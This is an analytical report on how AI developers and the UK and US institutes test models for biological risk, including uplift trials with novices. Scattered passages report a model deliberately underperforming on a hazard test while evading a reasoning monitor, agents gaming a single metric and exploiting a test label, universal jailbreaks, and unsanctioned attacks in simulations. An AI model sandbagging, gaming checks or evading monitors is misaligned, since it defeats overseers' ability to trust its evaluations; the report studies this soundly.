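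Ho and Berg examined how eight developers tested for biological risk. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common were the Virology Capabilities Test, parts of LAB-Bench, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg considered the virology test by far the most informative and the only one of the three that models had not largely saturated. They thanked four of the people behind that test for comments on their article, so their judgment is not entirely independent, but they gave clear reasons for it. WMDP often resembles a science quiz, and LAB-Bench asks models to find errors that its writers inserted into published procedures, although an attacker could look up the correct version.

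Ho and Berg had less to say about the other tests because developers disclosed so little about them. Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement in its trial with human participants would indicate significant additional risk, but people with only the internet already scored 25%. Five times that is 125%, and the system card did not explain whether a score above 100% was possible. Ho and Berg accepted that some details could help an attacker, but they doubted that this applied to something as basic as the range of possible scores.

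The amount of testing varied widely. Anthropic reported ten tests for Opus 4 and OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models, while Ho and Berg found nothing published on biological testing by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly found that July a high level of detail for Claude Opus 4, a moderate level for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and no tests for DeepSeek's R1. Official assessments that draw on system cards therefore contain the most information about the companies that publish most, which may not be the ones with the riskiest models.

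Ho and Berg agreed with sceptics that developers' tests hardly covered physical skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory. But they thought some sceptics exaggerated the importance of physical skill, since virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles, and some tacit knowledge can be put into words. They thought a model's good performance on the virology test should make even a sceptic somewhat more worried. Still, they found high scores "highly ambiguous" and harder to interpret than low ones, which they considered reassuring.

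### Saturated tests and changed thresholds in late 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI was running out of useful tests for its lower threshold. The table shows Astra's results on the four question sets.

| Question set | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory procedures, open-ended questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
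| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures, open-ended questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four as passes, but Astra passes the tacit-knowledge test only because of how OpenAI treats refusals. The test has 60 questions, so the difference between 63.3% and 90% is 16 questions that Astra declined to answer fully and OpenAI counted as correct. Counting refusals as correct is a sensible way to find the most a model might know, since someone could get around its refusals, but it can also make a model that refuses more appear more capable. OpenAI warns that some of Astra's large gains come mostly from its safety training.

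OpenAI adds that models may have saturated the tacit-knowledge test and the test on unpublished procedures, and it is considering retiring both. Retiring them would leave one clear pass, on the virology test, and one clear failure. Only 12 scientists set the human baseline for the test on unpublished procedures, so the 36.4% threshold depends on the scores of two or three people.

For the Critical threshold, OpenAI has introduced three new tests and kept one old one. In all four, the model has to predict the results of laboratory experiments, such as how changes to a protein affect what it does. Astra passed none of them. It came closest on the old test, where it scored 0.528, almost the same as its predecessor's score, against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI says the thresholds for the new tests were difficult to set and that it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

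The tests can also go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. In one test that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, and it was not told that only one would. Some earlier versions of Astra inferred this from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true".

Low scores have become harder to trust since Ho and Berg described them as reassuring. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor had caught nearly all of those that Astra's predecessor got wrong deliberately. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so this is not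 evidence that it held back on the biology tests. However, the conclusion that a model is below the upper threshold relies heavily on low scores.

Anthropic has redefined its upper threshold. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people develop new weapons and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic dates the revision to 26 May 2026 in its list of policy versions, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists it among the changes since the previous edition. The Next Web adds that, according to the risk report, Anthropic's models may already give significant uplift to the relevant people but do not meet the new threshold.

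The new definition may well be better, because the old one's "significantly help" could describe a good search engine. But the models might have crossed the old threshold, and Anthropic now reports that they have not crossed the new one. An official who compared Anthropic's conclusions from before and after May 2026 could easily mistake the change in definition for more reassuring test results.

Anthropic has also moved away from yes-or-no answers. *Section 2*, a summary of its card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that since February 2026 the company has put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on the overall level of risk. Google DeepMind has instead added a stage, called "Tracked Capability Levels", in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. An analysis entitled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels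 lead to assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a critical level. Both changes make sense because developers seldom have a definite answer, but they also make it harder to compare companies' conclusions.

Anthropic decided in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an expanded version of the team exercise. In a task on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, agreed with the decision but called assessments of this kind "a function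 of vibes" and asked what result would have led to a different one. Unless officials know that, they can't tell how close the model came to CB-2.

### Developers' incentives and their reply

Ho and Berg pointed out that developers have an incentive to under-report biological risks, or not to look hard for them, because finding one means more safety work. Developers may also be tempted to exaggerate the risks, because a warning can also serve as advertising.

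At the lower threshold, most of the visible choices make the model look more dangerous. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, and Anthropic assumes that a new model has whatever abilities it assumed for the previous one. These choices could be caution or advertising, but a company that mainly wanted to impress people would be unlikely to disclose that its large gains came from refusals, or to list its model's mistakes as Anthropic does. Safeguards also inconvenience legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, though it continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

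Understatement is a more serious concern at the upper threshold, where a positive finding would place a greater burden on a developer. When OpenAI thought that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks, it had to add safeguards even for its own staff, and it paused work that did not comply. In biology, the companies' conclusions at this level depend on small panels, cut-off scores that the companies choose and, in Anthropic's case, a definition that it had recently rewritten. None of this shows that a company has distorted a result. OpenAI declared Astra Critical for cyberattacks despite the burden, in a document that also introduced the model as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed".

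The developers respond that they publish uncomfortable findings voluntarily and prefer too much caution to too little. OpenAI said it announced its concern about cyberattacks early because the public and security researchers should know about such a shift. Anthropic said it disclosed its contractor problem partly so that other companies would look for similar gaps. When The Next Web reported the disclosure in August 2026, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

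Neither company claims its tests settle how much a model would help a real attacker. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do, because better prompting or further training might bring out more. It also says that further studies of people working in laboratories might change its decision to treat Astra as High. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how the help it measured would translate to the real world, and that it had paid for longer studies of laboratory skill to find out.

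## Government testing by the UK and US institutes

Government tests could check what developers report. AISI, the British institute, has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for models released up to October 2025. CAISI, the American counterpart, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but has published much less about biology.

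### AISI's results in biology and chemistry

AISI names none of the models behind the main results, which the table lists with their designs.

| Result | What AISI measured | Comparison | Missing from the *Trends Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models up to 60% better than experts at biology | Answers to more than 280 open-ended written questions | Experts, who scored 38% | Number of experts |
| Models almost 90% better than experts at troubleshooting | Answers to written questions about experiments that go wrong | Experts, who scored 44% | Number of experts |
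| 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for recreating a virus | Instructions written by non-experts who had a model | A group with only the internet | Number of people, success rates, time allowed |
| Novices "can succeed" at hard laboratory tasks with a model | Work in a wet lab | None given | Number of people, success rate, tasks |
| Models struggle to design plasmids from start to finish | Finding DNA sequences online and assembling them in a file | None given | A timed comparison with human designers |

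The 60% and 90% figures are relative to the experts' scores. A model that is 60% better than experts who score 38% scores about 61%, and one that is almost 90% better than experts who score 44% scores about 83%. Lower expert scores allow larger relative differences. In one of AISI's tests with photographs of laboratory problems, experts scored 64%, so even a perfect score would have been only 56% better.

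It is also unclear how qualified the experts were. AISI used people with PhDs in relevant subjects or "equivalent professionals", and its example of the latter is someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Such a person might know a lot about dangerous pathogens but have little idea why an experiment failed. The troubleshooting questions come from the same question sets, so policy specialists may have helped set the troubleshooting baseline too. The error bars on AISI's charts show how much a model's score varies between tasks, but not the uncertainty in the experts' average.

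The trend in the models' scores is more reliable than the size of their lead over experts. AISI wrote the questions privately and usually ran each task ten times per model. If the experts' average is wrong, it is wrong by the same amount for every model. On biology questions, models scored about 23% in 2022, which was 40% below the experts, and about 61% in 2025, which was 60% above them. A better panel of experts would not change the models' scores. The grading could still be a problem, because other language models mark the troubleshooting answers. AISI says that checking the quality of such graders remains a focus of its work.

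Models did worst at designing plasmids, circular pieces of DNA that researchers use in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences in online databases even when AISI gave them only general instructions, but they failed to complete the design, making errors such as joining sequences in the wrong order. AISI still suggests that AI help might cut this work from weeks to days. The tested models are more than a year older than those of late 2026, so their failures are a poor guide to what the newer models can do.

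### Writing a protocol and carrying it out

Most evaluations consist of short questions, so AISI has models write whole protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes the method. Language models grade each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means it lacks at least one essential component. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

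AISI then had "select" protocols tested in a wet lab to check the grades. It does not disclose how many it selected, how many worked, or who carried them out. If trained scientists did, the results show that the instructions were sound but not that a novice could have followed them. The executive summary leaves out the word "select" and says that the models' protocols have since been "proven feasible to implement in a wet lab".

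AISI also ran an uplift study in which people without a scientific background wrote protocols for viral recovery, the process of recreating a virus in a laboratory. Those with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 raises the chance of success by a smaller factor, which depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 10% of that group succeeded, their odds were one to nine, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a 34% chance, 3.4 times as high. If half of them succeeded, the other group's chance would be 82%, only 1.6 times as high. AISI does not publish the success rates, so readers can't tell which example is closer to the truth.

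The model still clearly helped, because even the bottom of the interval is well above 1. If it is a standard 95% interval from a simple comparison of two groups, it implies that AISI scored at least about 260 protocols, although one person may have written several.

Press coverage made the result sound stronger than it was. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that models made success "almost five times more likely", and that AISI had tested the capability in a real wet lab. The first claim confuses odds with probability. The second combines two separate exercises, since AISI describes its laboratory checks as tests of AI-generated protocols and does not report that anyone tested the protocols its participants wrote.

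AISI has evidence about people doing laboratory work, but it has published only two sentences of results. According to the first, novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to a model. According to the second, those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The first would be true even if only one novice had succeeded, and without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have succeeded with only a search engine. The second could mean that the model's advice helped, or that persistent people both ask more questions and do better work.

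These studies may be AISI's most important biological evidence because they address the link that written tests leave out. AISI wrote that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match a PhD researcher's laboratory support. It said in December 2025 that it aimed to release more of these results, but its blog had no post about them by late October 2026.

AISI also commissioned a more open study on cyberattacks, which RAND describes in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and had 157 participants, half of whom had AI tools. Publishing the equivalent numbers for the virus study would not help anyone recreate a virus.

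### How AISI gets access, and why it publishes aggregates

AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and announced further partnerships with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. The developers let its staff query models, sometimes before release or with different safeguards from those the public gets. AISI often cannot train the model further, and it does not always build special tools to improve the model's performance, so it warns that it may underestimate what models can do.

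For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with the companies, but it published some before the *Trends Report*. In May 2024, it released a short account of tests that included biology and chemistry. Late that year, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and named both models in the published results.

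AISI says it doesn't name models or developers because it wants to show trends rather than compare them, and that it withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. The risk of misuse is a good reason to keep the questions secret but a weak one for leaving out how many people took part. Ranking models by how well they help with virology could conceivably guide an attacker to the best one. It could also annoy companies whose cooperation AISI needs, though AISI gives neither as a reason.

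AISI has no general rule against naming models. In 2026, it published separate evaluations of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The public can therefore read a government account of how well Mythos Preview attacks computer networks, but must rely on Anthropic for information about its biological capabilities.

### AISI's biological research in 2026

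By late October 2026, AISI's blog listed two posts on biology for that year, both dated 26 October. They concern specialised biological tools, and the underlying papers name the models and give detailed results.

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents that write and run code could rebuild a biological AI tool from its published description. If they can, keeping a tool's code private protects against misuse less than developers might expect. The researchers, from AISI and SecureBio, gave four agents the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access, and made three attempts at each task. The researchers compared each rebuilt tool with the original on a single measure.

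All four agents roughly matched a closed-source tool for designing molecules, and they did as well when given only the abstract as when given the whole paper. Claude Opus 5's reproductions of ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences, averaged 109.5% of the original's score with the paper and 101% with the abstract alone. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3. Opus 5's best attempt reached 60% of the original's score, but almost all of its proteins lacked a basic structural element found in 98 of the original's 100. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by returning known structures instead of building a tool that generates new ones. The average attempt cost between $13 and $31.

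An agent could score above 100% without building a better tool, because the agents were optimising for the only measure the researchers used to judge them. Some agents may also have reproduced published code that they had memorised, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence of this. Memorisation is less likely to explain the result for the closed-source tool, but that tool was also the simplest of the three, which left little room for agents to do badly.

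The second study tested a safeguard used by some developers of freely downloadable biological models, who leave viral data out of the training material to make the models less useful for work on viruses. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. Leaving these proteins out made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. The computing for this cost about $80 even for the largest model, though the training would also require the right data and enough skill. In the *Trends Report*, AISI had described early evidence that removing harmful data could work but said it was unclear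 how effective this would be in practice. The new result suggests that the method is a modest obstacle.

Neither paper updates AISI's findings about chatbots and novices. Both papers also draw on a small group of specialists. Jasper Götting, who co-wrote the study of coding agents, and Lennart Justen, who co-wrote the one on filtering, both worked on the Virology Capabilities Test, and SecureBio staff co-wrote both papers.

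### CAISI's agreements and its testing

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It signed agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI in May 2026. By October, the government had renamed the body again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

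CAISI's agreements allow it to test models before and after release, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations were of models that remained unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which avoids the uncertainty over refusals in OpenAI's results for Astra.

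The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of government specialists that CAISI convenes. NIST gives no results and does not say how many of the evaluations covered biology.

The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 included biology, but both models are now far behind the leading ones. CAISI and AISI published another joint assessment, of Kimi K3, in July 2026, but it was about hacking.

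CAISI's recent work closest to biology is in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which CAISI developed with the company Scale AI. It consists of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, a subject the government chose. Scale tested roughly 30 models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

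Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. DualChem cannot measure that, because no novices take part. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy but prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions resemble anything an attacker would need to know.

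The most formal American arrangements for early access also concentrate on hacking. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Executive Order 14409, issued in June, set up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities. Participating developers are asked to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before trusted partners receive them. In August the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework, which Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) also describes as a test of hacking. CBS News reported on 10 September that the government had still not published the framework (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

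### How independent the testing is

A developer that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it, and an institute that embarrassed a company might get the next model later or with fewer permissions. Nothing published shows that this possibility has influenced a finding on biology, and AISI has published criticism of its partners' products on other subjects. In September 2026, for example, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

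AISI has also found "universal jailbreaks" in every system it has tested. These are methods of getting round a model's safeguards that work for many kinds of harmful request. In one comparison of protections against biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to get round one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get round those of another model released six months later. AISI did not name either model. It added that getting a model to comply does not show that its answers are accurate or that a novice could use them.

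Access can be limited even when a developer cooperates. Muthupandiyan and colleagues tried to include Claude Fable 5 in their study of coding agents, but the model refused the task, which suggests they were using a version with its safeguards on. But anyone can test freely downloadable models, such as Kimi K3, without the developer's permission.

The commerce secretary has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and related research, and NIST says that CAISI's agreements with AI companies support "voluntary product improvements". This work is useful, but it makes CAISI a partner of the companies it evaluates. NIST did not explain in its announcement who decides what CAISI may publish. A change of government can also alter the terms, as the renegotiation of the 2024 agreements shows.

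Part of AISI's work is to assess models against developers' own risk thresholds. If a company redefines a threshold, as Anthropic did in May 2026, a government finding that a model falls below it will mean something different. AISI also has some reason to emphasise striking results, as developers do, because its budget depends on AI being important. In a review of 2025, it wrote that the trends it had found "underline why having this capacity inside the UK government matters".

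The Federation of American Scientists objects that, under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the work. AISI's biology testing has a similar weakness. AISI writes the questions, chooses the experts, runs the tests and selects what to publish, and the *Trends Report* mentions no outside body that has repeated the tests.

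Government testers can do some things that developers can't. They can give the same private questions to rival companies' unreleased models, while a developer usually has to test its competitors' products with the safeguards on. They can also bring in people with classified knowledge of real weapons programmes to judge whether a proxy task resembles the hard part of making a weapon and whether a model's answer would help with it. A government can also authorise sensitive experiments that might put a private researcher in breach of national security law.

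Developers also have advantages over government testers, because they can retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities, examine its internal workings and read what their customers ask it. Government results are therefore better for comparing models than for establishing the limit of what any one model could do. The public can make little of that comparison, because AISI's charts don't name the models and NIST has released no biological results from CAISI's classified testing.

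## Experiments comparing people with and without AI help

The first studies to compare people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet were published in 2024, and they found that the chatbot made little or no difference. In trials with models from 2025 and 2026, people with a model did clearly better at writing plans and answering questions on a computer. The one large laboratory trial found no significant difference, but it used models from mid-2025, and so few participants finished the work that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

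### The first trials

Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND tested whether a chatbot helped people plan a biological attack. Their 45 participants knew varying amounts about biology and chatbots. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Judges scored the plans for viability. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) reviewed experiments of this kind in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They list 15 teams for the RAND trial and report that those with a model scored 0.94 times as high as those without. The difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily produce a gap that large.

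In a larger trial by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students did research tasks related to creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 1.15 times as high as those without it, a difference that was also not significant. GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Experienced people may therefore gain more from a model than beginners, but the trial was too small to establish this.

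Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific took part in both trials. The two results are therefore less independent than they look, and both trials used models that are now about three years old or more.

### Written plans with newer models

For its Claude Opus 4 system card in 2025, Anthropic had participants draft plans for acquiring a bioweapon. Vaccaro and colleagues report that people with Opus 4 scored significantly higher than people with only the internet, by a factor of 2.5. Since the internet group scored 25%, the Opus 4 group must have scored roughly 63%. People with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.7 and 1.5 times as high as the internet group, but neither difference was significant. Anthropic ran the trial itself and did not publish the number of participants.

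This result is why the *International AI Safety Report* uses the word "mixed". Participants only wrote plans, and the improvement was half the fivefold increase that Anthropic had set as its threshold for significant additional risk.

An earlier Anthropic trial of the same kind, for the Sonnet 3.7 system card, had produced a significant ratio of 2.1. Another trial of the same model produced 1.5, so an official who had seen only one of the results would have formed a different impression of the model depending on which one it was.

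Anthropic's later trials used harder tasks and better-qualified people. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to spend 16 hours writing a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average and did significantly better than the six with only the internet, but nobody in either group produced a complete protocol.

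Ten other biologists used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and averaged 6.6 errors, more than the 5.6 averaged by an earlier group of ten who used the even older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was probably not less helpful, because averages from ten people vary a lot and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to fit in their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself, and these averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists seem to have added little.

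Anthropic states that it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. This is a sensible baseline for judging how much AI has changed the risk overall. But a government deciding whether to worry about one new model would want to know how much uplift it adds beyond the models people can already use, which is bound to be smaller.

By June 2026, most of Anthropic's biology results no longer included a comparison group. To test Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had five teams of three non-experts use it to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but this was their own impression, and every plan still had critical gaps.

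The same card describes an earlier round of the crop-protection exercise that Anthropic repeated for Mythos 5.1. Two of the three teams of generalists outperformed all three teams that included plant-disease specialists, and Anthropic called this the strongest sign from any single test that the model might be near its upper threshold. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with five teams, the specialists did slightly better. Mythos 5.1 may have given slightly less useful advice than the earlier model, but with only five or six teams in each round, the order could also have changed by chance. Neither round included a team working without a model.

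### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners with biology problems that need only a computer. Staff of Scale AI and SecureBio ran the study with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and answered written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with models or without. Participants had 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those working with models could use several leading ones from early to mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

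Novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", according to the summary, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This is an odds ratio, like the one in AISI's study of written virus protocols, so it overstates the change in accuracy. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. That is still a large improvement, although novices with models were wrong more than 80% of the time.

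On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the expert virologists' average of 22%. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for three other benchmarks, and novices with models beat the experts on two of them. But the models often did better alone than with a novice. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models scored 25.3%. The novices sometimes ignored good advice or had no way to choose between two models that disagreed.

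The one task on which models did not help was designing a virology procedure. The researchers gave all participants the published paper that described the underlying method. The internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as no difference. They suggest that the main way a model could have helped was by finding the paper, which participants already had. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

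### Novices in a laboratory

Two published trials have compared novices doing laboratory work with and without an AI model. The smaller took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience the routine three-day job of getting harmless bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

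On the first attempt, one person with only the internet finished, compared with three who had o1. After a second attempt, the totals were three with only the internet and four with o1. A chemical test confirmed the protein in samples from two people in the internet group and three in the o1 group. Staff gave hints to anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap. Los Alamos paid for the study and OpenAI provided the model. In preparatory sessions, the researchers had tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, but it repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the machines didn't have.

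*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many of these novices knew some biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out for themselves which materials to ask for.

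The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots. The five tasks used harmless materials and together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question, registered before the trial began, was how many people would complete the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

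Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half.

Other results favoured AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

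The researchers then combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI would make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The estimate is still the best available summary of a trial in which most people failed the hardest tasks.

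This is almost certainly the trial whose results Bengio and colleagues were awaiting when they wrote the *International AI Safety Report*. Hong and colleagues name the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation among their funders. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The researchers consulted the funders about the design but did not give them control over it, and staff from several AI companies helped with the design and day-to-day running. A finding that chatbots make little difference is convenient for companies that sell them, but it would have been hard for a funder to steer the result, because the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them and the analysis plan was on record before anyone knew who had been in which group.

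### Whether the benefit shrinks as tasks become physical

The table puts the trials in order from paper to bench.

| Task | Trial | Participants | Models | Result with AI compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written plans | RAND, 2024 | 45, in 15 teams | Not named | 0.94 times the score; not significant |
| Written plans | OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | GPT-4 | 1.15 times the score; not significant |
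| Written plans | Anthropic, 2025 | Not published | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 times the score; significant |
| Written plans | Anthropic, 2025 | 21 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 times the score |
| Written plans | Anthropic, 2026 | 18 | Claude Mythos Preview | Significantly better protocols, none complete |
| Computer tasks | Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Several from 2025 | About 17% correct, against 5%; significant |
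| Bench work | Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | o1 | Four of five finished, against three of five; too small to test |
| Bench work | Hong and colleagues | 153 | Several from mid-2025 | 5.2% finished, against 6.6%; not significant |

The benefit looks smaller at the bottom of the table, but the rows differ in how many people succeeded without help as well as in how physical the work was. That starting rate greatly affects how much a model can multiply success. A model could in principle raise a 5% success rate 20-fold, but it could not even double the 55% rate in the cell-growing task.

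The fairest comparison is between the trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues, because both gave novices the leading models of 2025. The odds ratio, which allows for the trials' different baselines, was 4.16 for the computer tasks. The published percentages give a ratio of about 1.8 for growing cells, the laboratory task on which AI helped most clearly. The ratio was about 0.8 for the three central laboratory tasks together. This supports the view that models help less with laboratory work, although the two groups of novices differed and some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience testing language models.

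It is less clear that poor hands-on skill was the reason. AI helped with growing cells, which depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, both standard examples of tacit knowledge. It did not help with the DNA-assembly task, which depends much more on desk work, namely choosing the right pieces and chemicals. The models often got these choices wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were no more likely to be correct.

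Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a similar conclusion after SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding people back. If novices failed partly because a chatbot recommended the wrong DNA, a newer model that names the right DNA might help them, whereas a more capable model would not have helped much if their only problem had been handling equipment.

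Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI came to believe that it was helping them less, while those without it increasingly believed that it would have helped. These changes of opinion are a reason for caution about Anthropic's recent exercises, which rely partly on participants' estimates of what they could have done without the model.

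### What a small trial can miss

The Los Alamos trial shows how little a small experiment can detect. With five people in each group, a standard one-sided test, which Hong and colleagues also used, gives a significant result only if nobody succeeds with the internet alone and at least four people succeed with the model, or if one person succeeds with the internet alone and all five succeed with the model.

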